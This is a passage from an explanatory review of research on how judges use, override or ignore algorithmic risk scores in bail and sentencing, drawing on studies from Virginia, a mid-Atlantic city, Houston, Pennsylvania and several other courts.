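| 34 to 43 | Up 100% | 20 years |
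| 44 or more | Up 300% | 40 years |

The guidelines also recommend a prison term for everyone who scores 28 or more. The bottom and midpoint of the range do not change, so a judge can still comply by imposing a prison term within the ordinary range.

### Defendants on either side of the cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the nonviolent-offender tool's first years. They compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off, and so had a tick, with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly equally risky, as at Kentucky's cut-off, so a sudden jump in sentences is good evidence that the recommendation itself had an effect. They found no sign that officials had adjusted scores to move people across the cut-off.

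People just above the cut-off received sentences about 1.75 months longer than people just below it, according to the article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). The average sentence was 10.7 months. On a scale that gives less weight to very long sentences, the difference was about 24 per cent. The article's 2019 draft gave almost the same figure, 23 per cent, but with more statistical certainty. In the draft, people just above the cut-off were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

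Counting how often judges followed the recommendations would have given a different impression. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article that compares override rates, reports from Stevenson and Doleac's research that judges overrode 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion and 27 per cent of recommendations against it. Judges therefore diverted 43 per cent of people recommended for diversion and 27 per cent of the others, a gap of 16 points. Part of that gap would exist without any tool, because judges see much the same records. The gap at the cut-off avoids this problem, but it isn't directly comparable with the 16-point gap because a short jail term can count as diversion from prison.

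The effect did not come only from judges. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and the worksheets are ready in time for plea negotiations. A prosecutor who sees a tick may offer a better deal, which the judge may approve. Plea agreements often specify the sentence, and a judge who rejects one must hand the case to another judge. The comparison at the cut-off therefore measures how the recommendation influenced the court as a whole.

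### Why incarceration did not fall

Sentences also changed for defendants who were not near the line. The researchers used age, offence and criminal record to estimate the scores that defendants sentenced before the tool existed would have received. After the tool was introduced, the link between estimated risk and sentence length became 24 to 29 per cent stronger, depending on how they measured sentences. In the 2019 draft, sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7 per cent for the least risky fifth.

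To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with other felony defendants, before and after July 2002. If nothing else changed for only one of the groups, a difference in their trends would be the tool's effect. The main analysis covered 64,675 cases over four years:

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated effect of the tool | Standard error |
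|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 1.0 percentage point | 0.8 |
| Average sentence | Up 0.2 months | 0.2 |
| New felony conviction within three years | Up 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 |

Chance could explain all three increases, but the estimates are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.7 percentage points in incarceration or 0.3 points in reoffending. The legislature had wanted to divert a quarter of these defendants, so this is strong evidence that the tool missed its main target.

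The draft reported a statistically significant rise in reoffending of about one percentage point, but the main estimate in the published version is smaller and not significant. One alternative measure in the published appendix, new felony convictions within three years of release, still shows a significant rise of 1.6 points. Because reoffending can be measured in so many ways, one such result is weak evidence that the tool increased it.

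The recommendation could only encourage leniency, but incarceration barely changed because judges also reacted when the recommendation was missing. Although nobody had told them to be harsher with defendants whose box was empty, judges could infer that these defendants were not among the safest, and they seem to have diverted fewer of them than before. As in Dane County's bail trial, the changes in both directions nearly cancelled out.

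Sorting defendants by risk did not reduce crime, even though courts were locking up more of the riskiest people and fewer of the safest. One reason may be that the tool predicts poorly. Its AUC is 0.579, so given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it scores the wrong one as riskier about 42 per cent of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complicated model with many more facts, including race, but its AUC was only 0.591. They attribute the low accuracy partly to how similar the defendants are, since the tool covers only nonviolent offenders already facing incarceration. A tool can look much more accurate when it scores a more varied group, such as one that includes both teenage drug offenders and 70-year-old men leaving prison.

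They also considered whether prison had made people more likely to offend, cancelling out the benefit of confining them. In the 2019 draft, they found that incarceration instead reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing.

Courts appeared to use the scores less over time, according to the draft, though the published abstract does not mention this. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find the scores useful. Kentucky's judges also gradually moved back towards their old practices after the state's bail law. But Virginia's judges did not always have a score to consider, because only about 70 per cent of defendants who seemed eligible received one. Some of the others were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data, but commission staff said that officials were less likely to complete the worksheet when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

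### Shorter sentences for rape

In the draft, people who scored just above the sex-offender tool's first cut-off received sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it, as the commission had intended. Yet after Virginia introduced the tool, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24 per cent and the chance of incarceration by 5 percentage points. A separate paper by Stevenson and Doleac, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, reports the same fall for rape but a sharp rise in sentences for sexual assault. The draft had left sexual assault out of its before-and-after figures because a change in how the state calculated guideline sentences for that offence made the earlier figures hard to compare.

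Several judges suggested to the researchers that a low score gives a judge a second opinion to point to if a lenient sentence goes wrong, and the researchers prefer this explanation for the rape sentences. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar, except that in Virginia no one had recommended leniency.

Judges might instead have learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the worksheet ranks defendants without giving any rate of reoffending. But a judge who had regarded nearly every rape defendant as highly dangerous would now see no box ticked for most of them, and might conclude from the ranking alone that they were ordinary cases. The fall in sentences fits both explanations.

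### Leniency towards young defendants

Judges departed from the nonviolent tool in systematic ways. Stevenson and Doleac looked at which defendants received longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score. The second column of figures also controls for the guideline sentence, the judge and an alternative risk score the researchers built. The percentages are approximate conversions from their estimates.

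| Defendant | Compared with others who had the same score | With the further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (may be chance) | 7% shorter |
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |

Judges seem to have given some weight to youth itself as a reason for leniency, whereas the tool adds points for it. Those points are so many that a 20-year-old usually has a shorter criminal record than a 40-year-old with the same score, so a judge who ignored the score and sentenced on the record alone would also appear lenient towards the young. But the gap between younger and older defendants hardly shrinks when the researchers compare people with the same guideline sentence, which depends heavily on the offence and the record.

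After Virginia introduced the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences rose by about 12 per cent, both relative to older defendants. Judges reduced the effect of the tool's treatment of youth but did not eliminate it.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The answer depends on what diversion would have meant in practice, so they tried four versions. The figures are changes in percentage points:

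| Assumed rule | Share of eligible defendants incarcerated | Gap between under-23s and older defendants | Gap between Black and white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration for anyone with a tick | Down 19.3 | Up 12.1 | Up 3.4 |
| With a tick, no incarceration instead of jail, and 12 months in jail instead of prison | Down 7.3 | Up 7.6 | Down 0.2 |
| The same, with everyone else given the average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | Up 4.7 | Up 11.4 | Down 2.3 |
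| The same, but no incarceration for anyone with a tick | Down 7.3 | Up 15.8 | Up 1.2 |

Incarceration falls in three of the four versions. It rises in the third version, probably because everyone without a tick gets an average sentence, including defendants whom judges had chosen not to lock up. The relative position of young defendants worsens in every version, by roughly two to four times as much as it did in reality. The draft's main simulation produced a similar result, a 15-point increase in the gap between young and older defendants.

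Racial gaps are harder to predict. Chance could explain all four changes in the last column, although sentence lengths became clearly more unequal in the first version. White defendants were more likely to get a tick than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, mainly because of differences in previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Strict adherence would carry that disparity into sentences, but it would also stop judges from giving Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. These opposing effects may be why the results differ so much between versions.

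In practice, racial gaps did not clearly change statewide, but the 2019 draft found that they widened among the judges who responded most to the tool.

Strict adherence might not have reduced crime either. Stevenson and Doleac name less incarceration as its benefit and longer sentences for young people as its drawback. They had found that incarceration prevents some crime, so sending fewer people to prison would probably lead to a little more crime, though the people released would be those with the lowest scores. The simulations also hold the behavior of everyone except judges constant. If a low enough score guaranteed diversion, lawyers would have a much stronger reason to argue over each point on the worksheet, and prosecutors might choose charges that made a defendant ineligible.

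### Mistakes or other aims of sentencing

Leniency towards young defendants would be a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, and the researchers found no sign that judges were lenient because these particular defendants were safe. Judges gave up much of the tool's potential benefit by refusing to lock up the people most likely to reoffend.

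But sentencing has other purposes. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because immature and impulsive people are less to blame for what they do. A defendant's youth therefore makes him a higher risk but less blameworthy. A judge who sends a 19-year-old home despite a high score may still agree with the prediction. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict, because the researchers mistook such choices for prediction errors.

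This defence works well for age. The tool does not measure blame, so someone has to assess it, and Virginia left that to the judge. The score is advisory because sentencing involves more than risk, so it would be odd to count it as a failure when judges act on those other considerations.

This reasoning does not extend to race, since no lawful aim of sentencing calls for a longer sentence because a defendant is Black. The gap remained when the alternative risk score included race as a predictor, so it can't be explained by judges noticing a higher risk that the tool had missed, at least not one linked to race in the data. Black and white defendants may have differed in ways missing from the worksheets, such as the details of the offence or the quality of their lawyers. Even so, the same discretion that protected young people from the tool seems to have left Black defendants worse off than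 white defendants with equal scores.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk tool is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from its recommendations. The simulations support this conclusion for incarceration. They also show that young defendants would be worse off, since a rule strong enough to make judges divert every low-risk defendant could also stop them from being lenient toward the young.

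### Virginia's judges on the tool

In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) asked why judges so often fail to use risk tools consistently. They chose Virginia because the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American criminal law, had called it the leading state in using risk assessment to divert people from prison. In their first study, they examined the state's 2016 sentencing records. The tool rated 46 per cent of eligible offenders as low risk, and courts gave 42 per cent of those an alternative punishment. The rate varied greatly between judges and between judicial circuits.

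Secrecy cannot explain the lack of enthusiasm. *Assessing Risk*, an article on the same research in the journal *Judicature*, points out that Virginia publishes its tool and uses no proprietary software. A judge might distrust COMPAS because nobody can inspect its weights, but that objection does not apply to Virginia's worksheet, which has the points printed on it.

Garrett and Monahan's second study, a survey of the state's judges, suggests other reasons. Strong majorities agreed that sentences for eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account, but also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge can do little with a recommendation for alternative punishment if the county has no treatment programme. Stevenson and Doleac cite related research by Garrett and colleagues, which suggests that judges divert low-risk defendants more often where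 alternatives to imprisonment exist.

If that is right, some overrides in Virginia do not reflect the judge's opinion of the score. Building a treatment centre might raise the agreement rate more than improving the tool or training judges to trust it.

Other judges objected to the tool itself. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Another called risk assessment a tool that "aids but does not supplant judicial judgment". Some judges did not fully realise that risk assessment was available at sentencing, even though the result appears on the cover sheet. The researchers found this unsurprising because judges received almost no training.

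Garrett and Monahan recommend presenting risk information more clearly, giving judges more structure for using it, and monitoring their decisions. Clearer presentation would help judges who overlook the box or do not understand it, but it would do little for the judge who compared the tool to a psychic, or for one with nowhere to send a low-risk defendant.

### The latest counts

Judges now follow about half of the recommendations for diversion. In the year to June 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission received risk worksheets for 4,225 eligible offenders. The tool recommended an alternative sentence for 49 per cent of them, and judges imposed one in 49.3 per cent of those cases. Judges followed 44 per cent of such recommendations in the tool's early years, according to Stevenson and Doleac's draft, and 42 per cent in 2016, according to Garrett and Monahan.

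These figures do not show the decline in use that Stevenson and Doleac described, but they do not refute it. They measure only agreement, and judges could agree just as often while paying the score less attention. Around 2013 the commission also replaced the tool with two versions, one for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud offenders, and dropped employment and marital status as factors. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that these changes affected sentences, racial gaps or reoffending.

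"Alternative" covers a wide range of punishments. A third of the sentences that followed the recommendation included a jail term of less than 12 months in place of prison. Only 28 per cent included substance abuse treatment, although nearly three-quarters of the eligible offenders had committed drug crimes.

The commission also reports that judges agreed with the guidelines in 88 per cent of eligible cases. That figure is weak evidence about the risk tool, because the commission counts a judge as agreeing even if the judge ignores the tool's recommendation and imposes the ordinary sentence. Such cases make up about a quarter of the total.

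The group that the tool labels low risk has grown well beyond the safest quarter, and now includes 42 per cent of fraud and larceny offenders. In 2025 the commission proposed a revised tool for these offenders. It pointed out that the state had raised the felony threshold for theft to $1,000, so many of the offenders whose cases were used to develop the old scoring would no longer be felons.

Judges rarely use the extra years that the sex-offender tool allows. Among 61 people convicted of rape or similar offences whose scores had raised the top of the sentencing range, none received a sentence in the added part, and six received one above the extended range. For sexual assault, judges sentenced 12 of the 72 people with raised ranges (17 per cent) above the normal maximum. Among defendants whose scores were too low to raise the range, judges went above it in 23 per cent of cases, and had to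 give written reasons each time.

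## Whether judges' overrides improve on the tool

Courts keep risk scores advisory partly because they expect judges to catch what the tool misses. In the city where researchers have tested this most directly, about 90 per cent of judges would have seen fewer missed court dates and new arrests if they had released the same number of people but chosen them by the tool's scores. The other 10 per cent did better than the tool.

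### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own tool from local cases. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases.

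Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also contained details the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes on threats or mental illness. To improve on the tool, a judge would mostly have had to rely on these details.

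Judges released 54 per cent of the people the tool recommended detaining. Of those it recommended releasing, 12 per cent stayed in jail, some because they could not pay bail. The recommendation still seems to have influenced judges, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

### Comparing each judge with the tool

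A judge may override a recommendation because they want to release more people in general, or because they disagree about which people are risky. Only overrides made for the second reason test whether the judge can spot what the tool missed.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Their measure is

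difference = *M* − *A*

where *M* is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and *A* is the share who would have done so if the tool had chosen the same number of people. A positive difference means that the judge did worse.

Court records show *M* but not *A*, because some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, and the records can't show how they would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

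The court's rota offered a way round this. Judges took turns covering shifts day and night, so it was largely chance which judge a person arrested at a particular time and place would get. Each judge therefore dealt with similar defendants, but some judges released more of them than others. The researchers used those differences in three steps:

1. They took everyone with a score at or below a certain cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group released against the share of those released who failed, meaning that they missed court or were arrested again.
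2. They drew a straight line through the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line's height there estimates how many of the whole group would fail if the court released everyone, including the people who were really in jail.
3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave them *A* for the full range of judges' release rates.

Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of a group and 13 per cent of those released fail, while another releases 90 per cent and 13.5 per cent fail. A line through those two points reaches 14 per cent when everyone is released.

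The tool recommended release in 84.5 per cent of cases, and the researchers estimated that 13.8 per cent of those defendants would fail. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16 per cent of them failed, the judge's failure rate would be 2.2 percentage points higher than the tool's.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, the failure rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. After adjusting for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

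The first estimate is much more reliable than the second. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share is probably above three-quarters. The second has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40 per cent. The comparison with random choice also depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would fail if the court released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent. If the estimate is right, judges jailed people who were, on average, safer than those they released. But the gap of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error, so it could be due to chance.

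The researchers divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who were one point worse than the tool in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half, so luck does not explain why some judges did better than others.

Stricter judges also did not have lower failure rates among the people they released. Their rates would have been lower if they were good at picking out the riskiest defendants. The result fits the finding by Anwar and colleagues that judges who more often followed recommendations released far more people, with no difference in reoffending.

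The 90 per cent figure assumes that chance assigned cases to judges within each shift and period, and the defendants' recorded characteristics were consistent with this. It also assumes that the straight line remains accurate when extended to full release. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. Without the chance assignment, the data would have been compatible with any figure from 0 to 98 per cent.

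The third assumption is that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, which is the most open to dispute.

All 62 judges saw the scores, so the study compares judges who had the tool with the tool alone. It doesn't show how well the judges would have done without the scores.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They put a judge in the worse group only if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that the judge had done worse than the tool, so the better group probably included some judges who were no better than the tool. The better group's average failure rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, and the worse group's was 3.5 points higher.

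The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate is imprecise.

The researchers concluded that the groups differed mainly in how they used information that the tool left out. Judges in the worse group were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a particular concern noted by a pretrial officer, although both predicted failure. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group said they gave less weight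 to race when deciding whether to set money bail, and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

Judges in the worse group also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the rate in the better group did not clearly change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. One person's crime is almost no evidence about the next defendant, so these drops were probably overreactions.

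This evidence is weaker than the evidence that most judges did worse than the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it suggestive, because there were only 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues also coded the extra details in the written reports. Judges' typical responses to those details and to the tool's own inputs explained only about 1.0 of the worse group's 3.5 points, and almost none of the better group's advantage. The researchers could not identify exactly what else helped the better judges.

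These judges may have been better at setting conditions of release but no better at choosing whom to release. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevented some missed hearings or arrests, the judges would look better at predicting risk than they were. That would still be a benefit of discretion, but a court might get the same benefit by adding suitable conditions to the tool's recommendations.

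A court also could not simply give more discretion to the judges who use it well, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which of them had outperformed the tool.

### Overrides before an election

Judges may also override the tool less when their own jobs are at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who face partisan elections. It uses 38,953 hearings to compare 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who were not. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards.

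Judges' agreement with the recommendations changed after the vote, even though the recommendations were advisory throughout. This fits Albright's view that fear of blame shapes how judges respond to recommendations, although here it made them harsher. But a judge who became stricter with anyone who had a long criminal record would have agreed with more detention recommendations even without reading them.

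Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use the tool more effectively. The extra detention may still have prevented some of these failures. The tool recommended detention in only 20 per cent of cases. If judges jailed an extra tenth of that group, and three in ten of those people would otherwise have failed, the failure rate for all defendants would fall by 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to detect.

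### Magistrates' own rules in Houston

An override is more likely to be useful if the judge has noticed something particular about the defendant than if the judge is applying a private rule of thumb. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 misdemeanour bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no money in advance, and a secured bond, which does. The researchers did not study overrides of a risk score.

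The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. For each magistrate, they found all the small trees that reproduced the decisions nearly as well as the best one. About 18 per cent of decisions did not fit any of the trees for the magistrate who made them.

They then read the files for 100 of these exceptions and traced every one to a problem with the data. Some records contained mistakes, such as a form with more than one kind of bond ticked. In other cases the magistrate knew about events outside the county, or had heard details that the database didn't include. For example, two men faced the same charge of family assault, but only the one accused of a much less severe attack received a personal bond.

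After the researchers removed the exceptions, decision trees no more than five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were, because the exceptions were decisions that the trees got wrong. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66 per cent of decisions with the exceptions included, and a slightly more flexible tree matched 92 per cent without them.

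In the assault cases, magistrates considered facts missing from the data, as they are meant to do under an advisory system. But Manchanda and colleagues did not know whether defendants later missed court or committed crimes, so they could not test whether these exceptions were good decisions.

Magistrates also followed different rules from one another. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Decision trees built for two of the magistrates produced opposite results in 94 per cent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under.

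The gap between 76 and 55 per cent probably overstates how much depends on the magistrate, because removing the exceptions made each magistrate look more consistent and the magistrates did not all hear quite the same mix of cases. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases. Two who decided at random at that rate would agree about 71 per cent of the time, so the researchers' description of 55 per cent as close to random guessing is misleading. Still, if magistrates treat the same recorded facts so differently, many of their disagreements with any tool would reflect personal policy rather than special knowledge of the defendant.

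### What else a judge may weigh

A judge who does worse than the tool at preventing missed court dates and arrests may also have had other aims. This is a strong defence of overrides at sentencing, such as Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants. Angelova and colleagues accept that sentencing judges may have several aims.

The defence is weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. But a judge might still reasonably care more about a violent crime than a missed hearing, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of failure by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. However, they used the lowest available cost in each category, so a murder counted the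 same as an assault, and a judge who was especially good at preventing murders would have received little credit for it.

About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did, among defendants who would have behaved equally well. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so a trade-off in which judges accept more failures to treat racial groups more equally does not explain the main result.

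The study provides less evidence about the harm that jail does. Suppose one of two defendants is slightly riskier but is the only person caring for a young child. A judge who releases the parent and jails the other defendant may be acting humanely, but the choice would tend to count against the judge in the study. That judge would be going beyond the law in the city studied, but might be acting properly in a place where the law gave judges more freedom. Angelova and colleagues found that in each group they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. They did not report a similar test for parents or people with jobs.

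### Why Dane County's result looks different

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decisions to the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, the tool looked better than most judges.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two studies treated release rates. Without the PSA, Dane County's judge gave signature bonds to about 75 of every 100 defendants, while the PSA recommended them for about 64. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted this strictness against the PSA because they were testing the recommendations as the county had written them. Angelova and colleagues would have moved the cut-off until the tool also recommended signature bonds for 75, then checked whether those were the right people to release. A tool can do badly on the first test and well on the second if it ranks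 people accurately but the county sets the cut-off too strictly.

The studies also counted mistakes differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues included unnecessary bail, while Angelova and colleagues counted only failures among released defendants. This difference matters less when a judge and a tool release the same number of people, because the one with fewer failures among those released must also hold fewer people unnecessarily.

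The courts also differed. Dane County's judge decided at a hearing, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the hearing. The mid-Atlantic city had designed its tool for its own defendants, whereas Dane County used a national one. The Dane County trial involved only one judge, who may have resembled the 10 per cent of judges who beat the tool.

The two studies' findings are closer on overrides than on the tool as a whole. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the Dane County judge knew which PSA recommendations to reject, so the judge may have done better than the PSA mainly by being more lenient.

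## What judges and court staff say about using scores

In interviews, judges in four large American courts said they cited risk scores in some cases and set them aside in others, often depending on whether the score helped them defend a decision. Most judges in a Pennsylvania study ignored the state's sentencing tool, and some didn't know where to find its advice. Pretrial officers elsewhere admitted changing a tool's recommendation before the judge saw it.

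### Twenty-seven judges in four courts

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four urban counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan chose the counties partly for convenience and partly because they differed in their politics and risk assessment tools. The sample was not random, because court administrators forwarded invitations or suggested judges, but it included 44 per cent of the judges, a high share for a group that rarely gives interviews. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwest county.

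The judges described three kinds of pressure. They had a few minutes for each case and often little information beyond the police report. The law told them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. They also feared publicity, which judges in the South county summed up as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". Esthappan found that judges turned to scores when a score eased one of these pressures:

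| Situation | What the judge does with the score |
|---|---|
| No time to read the file | Judge Brown, who otherwise looks for the reasons behind a high score, goes straight to the number |
| A very high or very low score | Judge Williams finds it "most useful", and finds a middling score much less so |
| A defendant the judge already means to release on recognizance | Judge Miller advises following the tool as "more accurate than your gut" |
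| A victim who wants the defendant jailed | Judge Hall cites the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want" |
| A high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine | Judge Garcia rejects it because it reflects a long criminal history |
| A low score for someone accused of using a gun with an extended magazine | Judge Garcia orders detention |

Only some of this is selective use, which means following or disregarding scores for reasons other than the score itself. Judge Williams's habit depends only on how high or low the score is. An advisory system is supposed to allow objections like Judge Garcia's in the gun case, where the tool did not count the weapon. Judge Miller's advice is more troubling, because a judge who consults the tool only about people they already plan to release will mostly see scores that support release and will learn little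 from them.

One way to tell a principled objection from a convenient one is to see whether the judge applies it to both high and low scores. Judge Williams worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment. If so, the tool also makes people with jobs look safer than they are, and she should be equally wary of their low scores. The interviews do not show whether judges apply their objections this consistently.

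Esthappan's observations support at least one judge's account. Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched Judge Garcia use a standard script to rule on six cases in half an hour. In the seventh case, which involved a gun, Garcia interrupted a public defender who was citing the defendant's low score, and she ordered detention.

In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges routinely said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief remark about the case. Robson (2024) describes similarly strategic legal advocates in New Jersey, who use risk scores to help their clients although they oppose the tools.

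Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. The evidence that judges are selective is stronger than the evidence that this leads to harsher decisions. Judge Hall cited scores to resist a demand for jail, and Judge Garcia rejected a high score that she thought exaggerated the danger. Judges also told Esthappan that they could face a public outcry for releasing the wrong person, but not for detaining the wrong one. They therefore need a score more to defend release than to defend detention.

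The argument is more convincing for defendants with high scores. If a judge releases one of them and something goes wrong, critics can quote the score on file, whereas a judge who detains someone with a low score faces no similar risk of criticism. Esthappan acknowledges not having measured how the judges' habits affected release rates.

### Confirming what the judge already thought

For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. They theorized that judges with crowded calendars, like other people, make most decisions by quick intuition. A score might help by making judges stop and think when it contradicts their hunch. The "override" in the title refers to careful thought overriding intuition.

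The researchers used this theory to interpret the interviews but did not test it. Judges often described the opposite, letting their own reading of the defendant override the score. They looked for the reasons behind the facts, such as whether addiction explained a string of missed court dates. In domestic violence cases, they wanted the victim's statement and the police report. One judge was inclined to reject recommendations to detain people repeatedly arrested for public nuisance, who scored as very likely to miss court. She thought jailing them was counterproductive.

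Even the judges who most liked the PSA tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and thought it was more useful for younger and less experienced colleagues. A score used only as confirmation can't correct a judge's mistake and may make the judge more confident in it.

A few judges described a conflict between the score and their instincts. One found it "hard to wrap your head around releasing someone" charged with a serious burglary when the data suggested the person was safe. The researchers hoped for this kind of reconsideration, though the judge did not say how often it changed the outcome.

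Another judge estimated that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, the tool 60 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. DeMichele and colleagues did not check these figures, and better evidence suggests otherwise. In Dane County's randomised trial, giving the judge the PSA did not detectably improve decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who had seen the scores still made less accurate decisions than the tool alone would have.

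Esthappan cites an earlier national survey by the same team, in which 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores and 79 per cent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow advice they doubt. But the first question was about scores and the second about recommendations, and a judge can accept a lenient local policy while distrusting the prediction behind it.

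### The notice that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision. Others called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

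The tool's history explains much of this. In 2010 the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool. The commission's design gave each defendant between 0 and 18 points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions. An early version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public submissions, nearly all hostile. It removed the tool's most controversial parts one by one.

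In the final version, judges saw only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a recommendation to order a presentence report, in the hope that the report would lead to a more suitable sentence.

But the judges did not want to change when they ordered these reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and others almost never. Nearly half did not find them helpful, because in many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. In such a case, ignoring the tool probably served its purpose better than following it. One judge refused to make anyone wait eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

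Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the notice appeared on the sentencing form, and one, who did not believe the county had such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. More training might not have solved the problem, since one judge had an online course for judges running in the background while talking to Pruss.

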